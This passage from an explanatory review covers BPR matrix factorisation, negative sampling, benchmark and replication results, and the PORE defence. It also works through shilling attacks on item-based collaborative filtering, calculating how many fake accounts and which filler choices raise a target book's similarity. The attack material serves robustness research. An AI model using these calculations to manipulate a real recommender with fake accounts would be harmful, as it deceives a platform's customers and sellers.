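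Rendle and colleagues draw triples at random because the alternatives converge slowly. Their Netflix dataset yields up to 2.8 billion triples, too many to process before each step, and popular items would dominate the total because they appear so often as the observed item. Going through the data user by user is also slow, since it makes many consecutive updates to the same user and observed item. In a test with 16-dimensional vectors on data from an online shop, random drawing converged much faster than the user-by-user order. Rendle and colleagues set the number of steps in proportion to the number of recorded choices, which was usually enough even though training used only a small fraction of the triples.

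### The item bias

Some books are popular with almost everyone, and many versions of BPR-MF give each item an extra number for this, the item bias $b_i$:

$$x_{ui} = b_i + w_u \cdot h_i.$$

He and McAuley start from a formula that also has a constant for the whole site and a bias for each user. Both are the same for the two items in a triple, so they cancel in the difference between the items' scores and the model can drop them.

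The bias update has the same form as the others, but without a vector to multiply by. $b_i$ rises by $\eta(g - \lambda b_i)$ and $b_j$ falls by $\eta(g + \lambda b_j)$. In the worked example, biases that started at zero would move to +0.055 and −0.055. The score difference would end at −0.03 instead of −0.14, so a single bias step can change the score difference more than all the vector updates combined.

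An item's bias ends up reflecting its popularity, as the bookshop's 28 triples show. Dracula is the observed book in nine of them and the unobserved one in four, while Carmilla is observed in two and unobserved in seven. If the shop drew every triple equally often, Dracula's bias would tend to rise and Carmilla's to fall. The 2009 paper's formula for matrix factorisation has no bias term, but its authors' software includes one. *Revisiting BPR* (Milogradskii, Lashinin and colleagues, 2024), a replication study, found that the term helped on one large dataset and hurt on another.

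### Choosing the unobserved item

For each observed item, training needs an unobserved one to compare it with, called a negative. Rendle and colleagues sampled triples of a user, an observed item and an unobserved item uniformly. In a large catalogue, this produces many useless comparisons, because a random book is usually one the customer has no interest in and the model already ranks low. In his overview, Rendle names this as one of the two main weaknesses of plain BPR. The other is that AUC gives no extra weight to the top of the list.

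Popularity sampling draws popular items more often, on the assumption that the user has probably seen them and passed them over. An item chosen by $n$ users is drawn with probability proportional to $n^\beta$, and setting $\beta$ below 1 reduces the effect of popularity. With $\beta = 0.1$, an item with 1,000 times as many users as another is drawn only about twice as often.

Adaptive sampling uses the model's current scores and favours items it ranks high for the user in question. Rendle describes a version with a probability proportional to $e^{-r/\gamma}$, where $r$ is the item's rank and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the sampler favours the top. Ranking the whole catalogue for every draw would be far too slow, so the sampler takes a shortcut:

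1. It picks one dimension of the vectors, favouring those where the user's value is large and the items differ most.
2. It draws a rank, with low ranks the most likely.
3. It takes the item at that rank in a list sorted by the chosen dimension, counting from the bottom if the user's value there is negative.

The sorted lists are the same for every user and need only occasional refreshing, so each draw takes constant time. Another method, WARP, draws items until one scores close to or above the observed item. It then estimates the observed item's rank from the number of draws, and makes a larger update if the item ranks low.

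Many hard negatives, the ones a model scores highly, are good recommendations. An unread book near the top of Ana's list may be what she would buy next, and training on it as a negative pushes it down. *SAHC-NS* (2026) notes that many recent samplers draw a small pool of candidates and then select from it, and argues that choosing the hardest item from an already hard pool makes this mistake more likely.

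In *Towards Reliable Negative Sampling for Recommendation with Implicit Feedback via In-Community Popularity*, Chen, Lin and Xu (2026) compared three strategies under the same conditions. Their popularity sampler used an exponent of 0.1, and their hard sampler drew ten candidates and kept the highest-scoring one. The table gives nDCG on three of their four datasets.

| | Uniform | Popularity | Hard |
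|---|---|---|---|
| BPR-MF, MovieLens-100K | 0.264 | 0.254 | 0.250 |
| BPR-MF, MovieLens-1M | 0.238 | 0.237 | 0.239 |
| BPR-MF, Yelp | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.069 |
| LightGCN, MovieLens-100K | 0.281 | 0.275 | 0.288 |
| LightGCN, MovieLens-1M | 0.249 | 0.248 | 0.279 |
| LightGCN, Yelp | 0.062 | 0.060 | 0.071 |

Hard negatives improved BPR-MF by 23% on Yelp's sparse data about local businesses, made no real difference on MovieLens-1M and worsened results on the smallest film dataset. Popularity sampling barely differed from uniform sampling, as expected with such a small exponent. Milogradskii and colleagues got steadier gains from the rank-based adaptive sampler, which raised nDCG@100 from 0.388 to 0.401 on a set of 20 million MovieLens ratings, although it worked badly in models with item biases. Two studies reporting results for "BPR" may therefore have trained quite different recommenders.

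### The 2009 experiments

Rendle and colleagues tested BPR on two datasets. One held 426,612 purchases of 4,000 products by 10,000 customers of the online shop Rossmann. The other was a sample of Netflix data with 565,738 ratings of 5,000 films by 10,000 users. They removed the star values from the Netflix data, so the task was to predict which films a user would rate. For each user they hid one item, trained on the rest and measured AUC by comparing the hidden item with every item the user had not chosen. They did this for ten random splits, tuning each method's settings on the first and keeping them fixed for the other nine.

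Three of the methods used the same matrix factorisation model and differed only in training. BPR-MF used BPR. SVD-MF found the closest fit to the table of ones and zeros, and WRMF did much the same but gave the blanks less weight and penalised large parameter values. BPR-MF clearly beat both on each dataset. On Netflix, it did about as well with 8 dimensions as WRMF did with 128. SVD-MF got worse as the number of dimensions grew because it fitted the zeros too closely, a failure Rendle and colleagues had predicted for methods that fill in the blanks.

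They also compared two forms of item-based CF. Both scored an item by adding up its similarities to the user's past choices. Cosine-kNN used ordinary cosine similarity, while BPR-kNN learned each similarity by training with BPR. BPR-kNN did better, which suggests that some of the weakness of item-based CF comes from its fixed similarity formulas.

As a benchmark, Rendle and colleagues calculated the highest AUC possible when every user gets the same ranking. On Netflix this limit was 0.8801, and sorting films by their popularity in the hidden data, which no real system could know, gave 0.8794. Even cosine-kNN beat the limit by a wide margin, so all the personalised methods had learned something about individual tastes.

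These results support the claim that the training objective matters as well as the model. They are less informative about top-N lists, because they were measured by AUC, and a method can have a high AUC and still put the wrong ten items at the top. BPR's training objective also approximates AUC, while those of the methods it was compared with do not.

### The objective and the model

BPR needs only a score for each user-item pair, which any model can supply. BPR-kNN and BPR-MF use the same objective but otherwise have little in common.

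Many newer recommenders also train with BPR. *LightGCN* (2020), for example, treats users and items as points in a graph, with a link wherever a user chose an item. Each point starts with its own vector, and the model repeatedly replaces it with a weighted combination of its neighbours' vectors, then averages the results of all the rounds. It learns only the starting vectors, so it has as many parameters as matrix factorisation of the same size. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, LightGCN beat BPR-MF on all three datasets in the table. Both models used the BPR loss and uniform sampling, so the gain came from the model.

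This remains common practice. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026) trains a 64-dimensional LightGCN with BPR and uniform negatives, and *On the Impact of Graph Neural Networks in Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that many of the graph models it examines use BPR with extra terms. However, *Correct and Weight* (2026) calls BPR conventional and describes softmax losses, which compare an observed item with many others at once, as state of the art. An attack that succeeds against BPR-MF exploits the objective, the model or both, and only a test on another model trained with BPR can separate the two.

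### Why its evidence spreads

Matrix factorisation assumes that a few numbers per user and item can reproduce the whole table of preferences, which is known as the low-rank assumption. In the Netflix experiment with 8 dimensions, the model used 15,000 vectors, 120,000 numbers in total, to represent preferences for 50 million user-film pairs. Every user's score for a film uses the same film vector, so a change to that vector from one user's choices affects every user's score for the film.

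BPR-MF can therefore link two items even when no user has chosen both. Suppose two new customers buy Frankenstein and the Gothic novel The Monk, but not Dracula. Item-based CF ignores the indirect link through Frankenstein and gives The Monk a score of zero for Ana. In BPR-MF, Ben and Eli's choice of both Dracula and Frankenstein pulls those books' vectors in similar directions. The new customers' vectors move towards Frankenstein's, and The Monk's vector moves towards theirs. Ana's vector already points towards Dracula's, so it now points roughly towards The Monk's as well. If training ended with Ana at (1.2, −0.3), The Monk at (1.0, −0.2) and Persuasion at (−0.4, 1.1), her scores would be 1.26 for The Monk and −0.81 for Persuasion.

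The effect is not guaranteed, because the new customers' blanks for Dracula also create triples that push its vector away from theirs. With enough dimensions, the model can satisfy those triples by keeping the two groups of readers apart, while fewer dimensions force more sharing. Rendle and colleagues used between 8 and 128 dimensions. Milogradskii and colleagues got their best results with 512 to 1,024, which is still small compared with their catalogues of 20,108 films and 41,140 songs.

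*Graph-Theoretic Insights into Bayesian Personalized Ranking for Recommendation* argues that the BPR objective relies on paths of two links, such as those joining two books through a shared reader, and leaves out the wider structure of the graph. This fits the update rule, which changes the vectors of only one user and two items at a time. Evidence reaches more distant parts of the graph only because later updates start from vectors that earlier updates have changed, so it passes through a chain of readers and may weaken along the way.

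The sharing also makes the model hard to inspect. Item-based CF can show which past choices led to a recommendation, but Damak and colleagues describe BPR as a black box that gives users no reason for its suggestions and analysts little to examine. The Monk's place on Ana's list depends on vectors that thousands of small updates have moved, so no single record explains it.

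## Why researchers choose these two algorithms

PORE, the defence that Jia and colleagues published in 2023, works with any base algorithm. To illustrate this, they tested it on item-based CF and BPR. They chose item-based CF because companies have deployed it widely, and BPR because it achieved state-of-the-art results in benchmarks that Microsoft released. Their theorem already proves that the guarantee applies to every base algorithm, so the experiments measure how strong that guarantee is in practice, which depends partly on how good the base algorithms are.

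### Deployment at Amazon

On the algorithm's deployment, Jia and colleagues cite a 2003 article by Greg Linden, Brent Smith and Jeremy York on Amazon's item-to-item collaborative filtering. *RecSys 20×20*, a 2026 list of milestones in recommender research and industry, places Amazon's system among the first large industrial recommenders. Amazon measured the similarity of two products by how often customers bought both. The alternative, finding customers who resemble the current one, does not scale to a shop of Amazon's size.

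A shop can compute item similarities in advance, so the work for each visit depends on the length of the customer's history and hardly at all on the number of other customers. According to the milestone list, this let Amazon make recommendations in real time for hundreds of millions of people, and its "Customers who bought this also bought" feature became the template for other online shops. *IEEE Internet Computing*, which had published the article, gave it a test-of-time award in 2017.

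An award and a place on a list of milestones are evidence of influence, not of current use. The later industrial systems on the list work differently. In 2016 Google engineers described a YouTube recommender in which one deep neural network picked a shortlist from millions of videos and a second ranked it. TikTok's feed, which reached the United States in 2018, responds to signals such as watch time and replays. A two-stage platform could still use item-based CF to pick the shortlist, but an attacker's item would then also have to get past the ranking model. Results on item-based CF alone are therefore more informative about a shop that shows customers its item-to-item list directly than about a modern video feed.

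### Microsoft's benchmark

Microsoft's Recommenders package is a public collection of recommender algorithms with worked examples. Its maintainers compared eight of the algorithms on MovieLens-100K, a set of 100,000 film ratings. They trained the models on 75% of the ratings for 15 passes, tested them on the rest and scored lists of ten recommendations. Precision is the share of a user's ten recommended films that appear among that user's test ratings. Recall is the share of the user's test films that appear in the list. The scores below, rounded to three decimals, come from the OECD's *Recommenders* page, which copies the package's own description.

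| | nDCG@10 | Precision@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiVAE | 0.475 | 0.412 | 0.219 |
| BPR | 0.442 | 0.388 | 0.213 |
| LightGCN | 0.420 | 0.380 | 0.144 |
| NCF | 0.396 | 0.347 | 0.181 |
| SAR | 0.382 | 0.331 | 0.176 |
| FastAI | 0.148 | 0.130 | 0.054 |
| SVD | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.033 |
| ALS | 0.044 | 0.048 | 0.018 |

Jia and colleagues are right that BPR beat LightGCN and NCF, a neural form of collaborative filtering, but it came second to BiVAE, a type of autoencoder. BiVAE was first on every measure, and BPR was between 3% and 7% behind it on the three in the table. BiVAE was already in first place in *Recommenders*, a copy of the package's description from the summer of 2021, two years before PORE appeared.

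The benchmark is also weak evidence that any algorithm is state of the art. It covers one small dataset, and the maintainers took their settings from the literature instead of tuning each model. They present the comparison as an illustration of how to evaluate algorithms, and in 2021 they headed it "Preliminary Comparison". The order of the middle rows is uncertain, since Chen and colleagues found LightGCN ahead of BPR-MF on the same dataset. The scores for BPR, SAR and BiVAE in GitPedia's *Recommenders*, a copy from June 2026, match those on the 2021 page to six decimal places, although the copy lists a different computer.

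The bottom rows do support choosing BPR over SVD, an older kind of matrix factorisation. SVD predicted star ratings most accurately in the benchmark, with a root mean squared error of 0.94 stars, yet fewer than one of its ten recommendations was relevant. SAR had by far the largest error, 1.25 stars, but more than three of its ten recommendations were relevant. Anyone studying attacks on top-N lists needs a base algorithm that produces good lists, and a model that predicts ratings well may not.

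### The item-based recommender in PORE's tests

Jia and colleagues say they used public implementations from Microsoft's package, which has no algorithm called item-based CF. Its nearest equivalent is SAR, the Simple Algorithm for Recommendation. The scores on MovieLens-100K show which algorithm they used.

| | Microsoft's benchmark | PORE experiments, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| SAR or item-based CF, precision | 0.330753 | 0.330753 |
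| SAR or item-based CF, recall | 0.176385 | 0.176385 |
| BPR, precision | 0.388229 | 0.349841 |
| BPR, recall | 0.212522 | 0.181807 |

PORE's item-based recommender is almost certainly SAR, because their scores agree to six decimal places, which would be very unlikely unless the same algorithm had run on the same split of the data.

The source code of Recommenders shows how SAR works:

1. It records each user's ratings as weights, called affinities. An optional setting makes older ratings count for less.
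2. It counts how many users rated each pair of items, ignoring the stars.
3. It turns the counts into similarities. Seven formulas are available, and the default is the Jaccard index, the number of users who rated both items divided by the number who rated at least one.
4. It scores an item for a user by multiplying each of the user's affinities by the similarity between that item and the one rated, then adding up the results.

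SAR has no shrinkage and no limit on the number of neighbours, and its default score is a sum rather than the weighted average usually used for star ratings. Jia and colleagues describe item-based CF as computing similarities from rating scores, but SAR does not use the ratings in any of its similarity formulas.

In the five-customer bookshop, two customers rated both Dracula and Frankenstein and five rated at least one of them, so the pair has a Jaccard similarity of 0.4. Dracula and Persuasion also have a similarity of 0.4, as do Emma and Frankenstein, and Emma and Persuasion. Ana gave Dracula 5 and Emma 2, so SAR gives both Frankenstein and Persuasion a score of 5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.8 for her. Cosine similarity with a weighted average predicted 4.4 for one and 2.6 for the other. In SAR, her low rating of Emma slightly raises the scores of similar books. Carmilla scores 1.25 and drops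 from first place to last. A fake account's one-star rating would link two books in SAR as strongly as a five-star rating, so PORE's results on "item-based CF" apply to a version of the method that makes very little use of dislikes.

BPR's precision in the PORE experiments was 10% below Microsoft's figure, and its recall was 14% below. SAR's scores are identical in both, so the test data must have been the same and the gap comes from the training. Different settings or a different random start could explain it. The BPR model that Jia and colleagues tested had lower precision than LightGCN, which scored 0.380 in the benchmark they cite as their reason for choosing BPR.

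### How much BPR depends on its implementation

The 2009 paper on Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR) had 6,624 citations by May 2024, and many researchers use BPR as a baseline for new methods. Milogradskii and colleagues checked whether public versions of BPR are good enough for that role. They compared five third-party libraries with MyMediaLite, which BPR's inventors helped to write, and then built their own version.

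Of the libraries, only Elliot had every feature of the original. Most of the others used one penalty on large parameter values instead of the three in the 2009 paper. The team tuned four of the libraries and compared the best results with those of other models on a large film dataset and on the Million Song Dataset, which has listening records for 571,355 users. The table gives nDCG@100.

| | MovieLens-20M | Million Song Dataset |
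|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 0.1906 | 0.0582 |
| BPR, RecBole | 0.1785 | 0.0117 |
| BPR, LightFM | 0.1843 | 0.0575 |
| BPR, Implicit | 0.2880 | 0.2567 |
| BPR, Cornac | 0.3691 | 0.3114 |
| BPR, their own version | 0.4012 | 0.3289 |
| Mult-VAE | 0.4158 | 0.2973 |
| EASE | 0.4215 | 0.3907 |

Milogradskii and colleagues report a loss of up to 50% in some implementations, but their table contains larger losses. RecBole's BPR scored 56% below their own implementation on the film data and 96% below it on the songs. Both RecBole and LightFM did worse than an unpersonalised list of the most popular items.

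They trace much of the trouble to the optimiser, the rule that turns each training example into a change in the model. The original BPR uses plain stochastic gradient descent, updating the model after each triple. RecBole uses Adam and LightFM uses Adagrad, which adjust the size of each step according to earlier ones. With uniform sampling, most triples are easy and call for tiny changes. Adam keeps a running average of recent changes, so the larger change from a rare informative triple is diluted by the tiny ones before it. Adam's results improved when it gave less weight to past changes, which supports this explanation. In their own code, replacing the plain optimiser with another adaptive one, RMSProp, cut nDCG@100 on MovieLens-20M from 0.388 to 0.221.

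The right settings also depend on the data. Without item biases, the three separate penalties of the 2009 paper gave results 6% better than a single shared penalty on the films but 10% worse on the songs. A researcher who copies good settings from one dataset to another can lose accuracy without noticing.

The same study gives the best support for Jia and colleagues' view that BPR is a strong algorithm. The tuned version beat Mult-VAE, a neural autoencoder, by 10% on the Million Song Dataset but trailed it by about 4% on the film data. The team also trained on older behaviour and tested on newer behaviour, which is closer to what a real service faces. In that test, BPR came first on Yelp's data about local businesses and was level with EASE and Mult-VAE on the film data.

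EASE beat BPR on both datasets in the table. Like item-based CF, it is an item-to-item method, but it learns the weights between items from the data instead of computing them with a fixed formula. EASE is newer and much stronger than item-based CF, but PORE's experiments leave it out.

Microsoft's package takes its BPR from Cornac, the best of the third-party versions, so Jia and colleagues avoided the worst failures. Other robustness studies may not have avoided them. RecBole is one of the most widely used libraries in recommender research, and an attack on "BPR" with RecBole's default optimiser may have targeted a model that had barely learned anything.

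### What a weak base algorithm does to a robustness result

Suppose the bookshop's BPR model has learned only which books sell well. Every customer sees the same ten bestsellers, and the tenth has 400 buyers. The author of Gull would need roughly 400 fake accounts to get her book onto the list. If the model had learned customers' tastes, a few dozen accounts linking Gull to Gothic novels might be enough to reach customers who like Gothic fiction. The failed model would look much more robust because it doesn't use the information that the attacker manipulates.

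Bad training can also make a model look fragile. If the scores are close to random, the tenth and eleventh books are nearly tied, and any change in the data reshuffles the list, as does retraining the model from a different random start. A researcher who compares lists before and after an attack would then blame the fake accounts for changes that would have happened without them.

Accuracy also limits certified precision, which is a proven minimum for the share of relevant items in the list under attack. This minimum cannot be higher than the precision without an attack. If poor training leaves two relevant books in a list of ten where good training would have found four, the highest possible certified precision falls from 0.4 to 0.2. A difference in certified precision between item-based CF and BPR may therefore come from their accuracy, their resistance to fake accounts, or both.

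A weak baseline can also make a defence look better than it is. Combining many models tends to smooth out the errors of each, so a defence that does this may appear to preserve accuracy, or even improve it, because the single model it replaces was poorly trained. On MovieLens-1M with no attack, PORE's combination of BPR models had a precision of 0.363, against 0.324 for a single BPR model. Better settings for the single model might have reduced that gain.

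The simplest safeguard is to report each base algorithm's accuracy without an attack alongside the accuracy of a popularity list. With that comparison, readers would have spotted the RecBole and LightFM failures at once. Tuning the algorithms with equal effort also matters, because in the replication study two versions of BPR differed more from each other than the best version did from EASE.

### Cheap retraining, public code and few settings

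Robustness research needs many training runs. PORE's standard experiment trains 100,000 recommenders for each dataset, each on the ratings of a few hundred randomly chosen users. On a single processor, this would take 28 hours at one second per model and 69 days at one minute per model. The models can train in parallel, but the total computing time still grows with the time each one takes. Jia and colleagues made item-based CF their default because it trains quickly. For MovieLens-10M, which has ten million ratings, they used item-based CF alone and cut the number of models to 1,000.

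The same problem arises on a smaller scale in attack studies. Testing five attacks at four sizes on 20 target items takes 400 training runs for each recommender and dataset, and repeating the runs multiplies that number.

SAR suits robustness research because it has no training loop. It counts item pairs once and applies a formula. Adding a fake account raises the count by one for each pair of items it rated, so a researcher could update the table without rebuilding it. Because SAR also gives the same list every time for the same data, any change after an attack must come from the fake accounts. BPR starts from random vectors and draws random triples, so a careful researcher has to train it several times with and without the attack to separate the attack's effect from chance.

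Both algorithms are also convenient to use. Microsoft's package provides them under a free licence, with shared tools for splitting data and scoring recommendation lists. Both run on an ordinary processor, whereas the maintainers recommend a graphics processor for the package's deep learning models.

The claim that the two algorithms have few settings is true of SAR, where the main choices are the similarity formula, the minimum number of shared raters and whether to discount old ratings, but much less true of BPR. Milogradskii and colleagues counted 64 combinations of item bias, penalty, optimiser and sampler for each dataset, and estimated that testing them all would mean training more than 5,000 models. They instead ran 14 experiments on each dataset, which still took over 1,000 models, and chose the vector length separately.

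The strongest scientific argument for the pair is that the two algorithms have different inductive biases, though Jia and colleagues do not give this reason. A defence that makes learned vectors more stable could succeed on both BPR-MF and LightGCN, and a study of only those two models would make it look general. It could not be applied to SAR, which has no learned vectors.

### Whether the pair is standard

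Both algorithms are famous. The 2026 milestone list includes Amazon's item-to-item method among the applications and BPR among the fundamentals, and describes BPR as one of the most widely adopted training objectives in the field. But their fame doesn't explain why researchers usually pair them in experiments.

Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, counted the algorithms used in 50 papers from the reproducibility track of RecSys, the field's main conference, between 2020 and 2025. Of the 186 algorithms, only six appeared ten or more times: matrix factorisation, BPR, a popularity list, GRU-based recurrent neural networks, LightGCN and NeuMF, a neural version of matrix factorisation. Item-based CF, which the survey lists as ItemKNN, was not among them.

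| Algorithms in the same paper | Papers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| BPR and popularity list | 9 |
| Item-based CF and popularity list | 6 |
| BPR and LightGCN | 6 |
| BPR and item-based CF | 5 |

All five papers that used both BPR and item-based CF also used a popularity list, so the two were part of a larger set of baselines. One paper in ten used both, which makes the combination familiar but not standard. The survey covers work on whether published results hold up, most of it about accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence about attacks and defences. It also groups different implementations under one name, so the "BPR" entries could hide differences as large as those in the replication study.

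Studies of fake accounts give more direct evidence. The next table lists recommenders from five recent ones.

| Study | Recommenders tested include |
|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, 2023 | Item-based CF, BPR-MF |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2024 | Matrix factorisation trained on pairs, three neural recommenders |
| Mao and colleagues, 2025 | WRMF, two autoencoders |
| Xie and colleagues, 2026 | WRMF, BPR-MF |
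| *CoSimRec*, 2026 | LightGCN |

Five studies are too few to describe the whole field, but their choices are consistent with the survey. Four of the five use some form of matrix factorisation, and the fifth uses LightGCN, which also learns vectors and usually trains with BPR. Item-based CF entered this literature earlier, with the experiments of Lam and Riedl and of Mobasher and colleagues, when comparing items directly was a leading commercial method.

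In their review of the subject, Jia and colleagues similarly write that early attacks were not tailored to the algorithm, while later ones target a particular kind of recommender, such as those based on association rules, graphs, matrix factorisation or deep learning. Association rules are the closest to item-based CF, since they also rely on items that occur together.

BPR is close to a standard choice, both as a baseline and for training other models, while researchers use item-based CF only occasionally. A researcher who wants results comparable with recent attack papers would have to add a graph model or an autoencoder to the pair. Dropping item-based CF to make room would save little computing time and would remove the only recommender in the test that does not depend on learned vectors.

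## How fake ratings change item-based recommendations

Item-based CF has no learned vectors, so fake accounts can affect it only by changing the table of item similarities. The bookshop predicts Ana's rating of Gull from her own ratings of other books, so a fake account's five-star rating of Gull never enters the calculation directly. In user-based CF, a fake account that resembles Ana can become one of her neighbours, and its rating of Gull then directly enters her prediction. To attack item-based CF, the author of Gull has to make her novel look similar to books that genuine customers already like.

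### Adding shared readers

The effect is easiest to calculate for implicit data and cosine similarity. Let $a$ be the number of people who chose the target item, $b$ the number who chose a neighbouring item, and $c$ the number who chose both. Their similarity is $c/\sqrt{a\,b}$.

A fake account that chooses both items adds one to each of the three counts, so $m$ such accounts change the similarity to

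$$\text{sim}' = \frac{c+m}{\sqrt{(a+m)(b+m)}}.$$

These accounts cannot lower the similarity. Its square is the product of $c/a$, the share of the target's readers who also read the neighbour, and $c/b$, the share of the neighbour's readers who also read the target. The accounts add the same number to the top and bottom of each fraction. Since neither fraction can exceed 1, this either raises it or leaves it at 1.

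Suppose the bookshop has grown and Dracula now has 400 readers. Gull has 20, and two of them also read Dracula, so the similarity is 2/√(20 × 400), or 0.022. The author adds 20 fake accounts that choose both books, which raises the similarity to 22/√(40 × 420), or 0.170. Rebecca also has 400 readers and shares 40 of them with Dracula, giving a similarity of 0.100. If the 20 fake accounts chose Rebecca and Dracula instead, they would raise that similarity only to 60/420, or 0.143.

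Gull gains more because it has so few genuine readers. The fake accounts double its readership and supply 20 of the 22 readers it now shares with Dracula, whereas Rebecca already shared 40 genuine readers with Dracula. If the last book on Dracula's stored list of neighbours has a similarity of 0.15, Gull gets onto the list and Rebecca doesn't.

For a new book with no genuine readers, the formula reduces to $\sqrt{m/(b+m)}$. Twenty fake accounts would give such a book a similarity of 0.632 to a niche novel with 30 readers, 0.218 to Dracula and 0.063 to a bestseller with 5,000 readers. The fake accounts therefore link the new book most strongly to books that few customers have read, and only weakly to bestsellers, where a link could reach thousands of people.

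Gull's gain also depends on the similarity formula. The next table shows the same calculation with Koren and Bell's shrinkage factor (λ = 100) and with the Jaccard index, the default in Microsoft's SAR.

| Similarity to Dracula | Gull, before | Gull, after | Rebecca, before | Rebecca, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.022 | 0.170 | 0.100 | 0.143 |
| Cosine with shrinkage | 0.0002 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.053 |
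| Jaccard index | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.077 |

Gull overtakes Rebecca only under plain cosine. Shrinkage discounts a similarity based on 22 shared readers more heavily than one based on 60. The Jaccard index divides by everyone who read either book, and Dracula's 400 readers keep that total large however obscure the target is. An attack that promotes an unknown item should therefore look stronger in a study that uses plain cosine than in one that uses SAR with its default settings. Shrinkage does not stop the attack, because the fake accounts also supply the shared readers that it counts.

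With implicit data, an attacker who wants to demote a book can only weaken its links to neighbouring books, by adding accounts that choose the book and none of those neighbours. This lowers the similarity to $c/\sqrt{(a+m)\,b}$. Halving it takes three fake readers for every real one, which is 60 accounts for Gull and 1,200 for Rebecca.

### Random fillers can weaken the link

Now suppose each of the 20 fake accounts chooses Gull plus 50 random books from a catalogue of 2,000. Each account has a 1 in 40 chance of including Dracula, so on average the 20 accounts add only half a shared reader, but all 20 add to Gull's readership. The similarity between the two books falls slightly, from 0.022 before the attack to about 2.5/√(40 × 400.5), or 0.020. Each account would need about 83 random books to keep the similarity at 0.022.

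The fillers do create links to Gull, but these are spread over the whole catalogue. If a book has five readers, none of whom has read Gull, there is about a 40% chance that at least one fake account chooses it. A single fake account would raise the book's similarity to Gull from 0 to 0.065, and that link could only lead to Gull being recommended to the book's five readers.

Fillers also become more similar to each other. Suppose Frankenstein has 300 readers and shares 100 of them with Dracula, which gives a similarity of 0.289. If the 20 fake accounts choose Gull, Dracula and Frankenstein, the similarity between the two classics rises to 0.327. Frankenstein then competes with Gull for places on the lists of Dracula's readers, so the attack partly promotes a competing book.

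### Random, average and bandwagon attacks on star ratings

With star ratings, the attacker chooses both the filler items and their ratings. Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, defines the common attacks by splitting a fake account's ratings into three parts: the target, selected items that the attacker picks for a reason, and fillers picked at random. An attack that promotes an item always gives the target the highest rating.

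| Attack | Selected items | Ratings of the fillers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Scattered around the site's average |
| Average | None | Scattered around each item's own average |
| Bandwagon | Bestsellers, with the highest rating | Scattered around the site's average |
| Segment | Favourites of one group of users, with the highest rating | The lowest rating |

The adjusted cosine shows why these choices matter. A single fake account with average rating $\bar r$ adds the following amount to the numerator of the similarity between the target $t$ and another item $j$:

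$$(r_t - \bar r)(r_j - \bar r).$$

For an account whose ratings average 3.6 and which gives the target a 5, the first bracket is 1.4. In a random attack, the second bracket is positive about as often as it is negative, so the contributions nearly cancel over many accounts. In an average attack, the fake accounts give an item that the public rates 4.4 about 4.4, and each account contributes about 1.4 × 0.8, or 1.1. The target becomes similar to items that genuine users tend to rate highly. In a bandwagon attack, each account contributes about 1.4 × 1.4, or 2.0, for each bestseller and almost nothing for the fillers. However, a bestseller already has thousands of genuine raters, so a few dozen fake ones have little effect on its similarities.

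### Why a weighted average limits the attack

Raising the similarity between two items does not always raise a prediction. The usual prediction is an average of the user's own ratings, weighted by similarity, so it cannot exceed the user's highest rating. This limit also holds when some similarities are negative, because a negative similarity lowers the numerator and raises the denominator.

Cleo gave Dracula a 2 and gave Emma and Persuasion a 5 each. If Dracula is the only one of these books linked to Gull, her predicted rating for Gull is 2.0, whether the similarity between Dracula and Gull is 0.17 or 0.9. Adding a thousand more fake accounts that link the two books would not change her prediction. Ana gave Dracula a 5, so the same link gives her a prediction of 5.0. To raise Cleo's prediction, the attacker has to link Gull to Emma or Persuasion. If Gull had a similarity of 0.3 to Emma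 and 0.1 to Dracula, her prediction would be (0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 2)/0.4, or 4.25.

Koren and Bell's version does not have this limit, because it starts from a baseline that includes the item's general rating level. If Gull's 20 genuine ratings average 3.0, 20 fake fives raise its average to 4.0, and its baseline rises for every customer, including those who have never read a book linked to it.

The plain sum has no limit either, since each new link adds to the score. In SAR, a similarity of 0.17 between Gull and Dracula adds 5 × 0.17, or 0.85, to Gull's score for Ana. It also adds 2 × 0.17, or 0.34, to Gull's score for Cleo, even though she disliked Dracula. But a single link is rarely enough under the sum, as Carmilla's low score for Ana showed, so the attacker needs links to many of the customer's books. PORE's experiments used the sum, so their results may not apply to the other scoring rule.

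### Lam and Riedl's comparison with user-based CF

Lam and Riedl ran 24 experiments covering every combination of two algorithms, two kinds of fake account, two aims and three attack sizes. Their item-based recommender measured similarity with the adjusted cosine, ignored negative similarities and averaged the user's ratings of the 20 most similar items. The user-based recommender also used 20 neighbours. The 22 target films ranged from a future release with no ratings to a favourite with 2,654.

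The next table gives results for 100 fake accounts. RandomBots carried out the random attack, and AverageBots carried out the average attack. The list columns show the change in the number of target films on a typical top-40 list, counting ties as if the system ordered them at random.

| | Change in predicted rating, user-based | Change in predicted rating, item-based | Change on top-40 lists, user-based | Change on top-40 lists, item-based |
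|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandomBots promoting | +0.830 | +0.069 | +1,649% | +229% |
| AverageBots promoting | +1.300 | +0.471 | +1,918% | +117% |
| RandomBots demoting | −0.759 | +0.092 | −32% | +333% |
| AverageBots demoting | −0.956 | −0.361 | −75% | −71% |

The difference between the algorithms is larger than it looks in the percentages, because they started from different levels. Before the attack, a user-based list contained an average of 0.57 of the 22 target films, and 100 AverageBots raised this to between 11 and 12. The same attack raised the item-based average from 0.24 to about 0.5. Twenty-five RandomBots, the weakest promotion attack, moved user-based predictions slightly more than 100 AverageBots moved item-based ones.

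The AverageBots moved item-based predictions much further than the RandomBots did, as expected from the adjusted cosine. However, they pushed only 0.1% of the item-based predictions for target films to five stars, compared with 48% of the user-based ones. Lam and Riedl had noticed in earlier work that item-based CF seldom predicts very high or very low ratings. This is because each prediction is a weighted average, and an average of 20 ratings equals 5 only if the user gave five stars to all 20 films.

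Adding more than 25 AverageBots did not help the attacker on item-based lists. The number of target films on a typical list rose by 158% with 25 bots, 154% with 50 and 117% with 100, even though predicted ratings kept rising as bots were added. One possible reason is that the bots also made well-liked films more similar to one another, which would have raised the scores of the films competing with the target.

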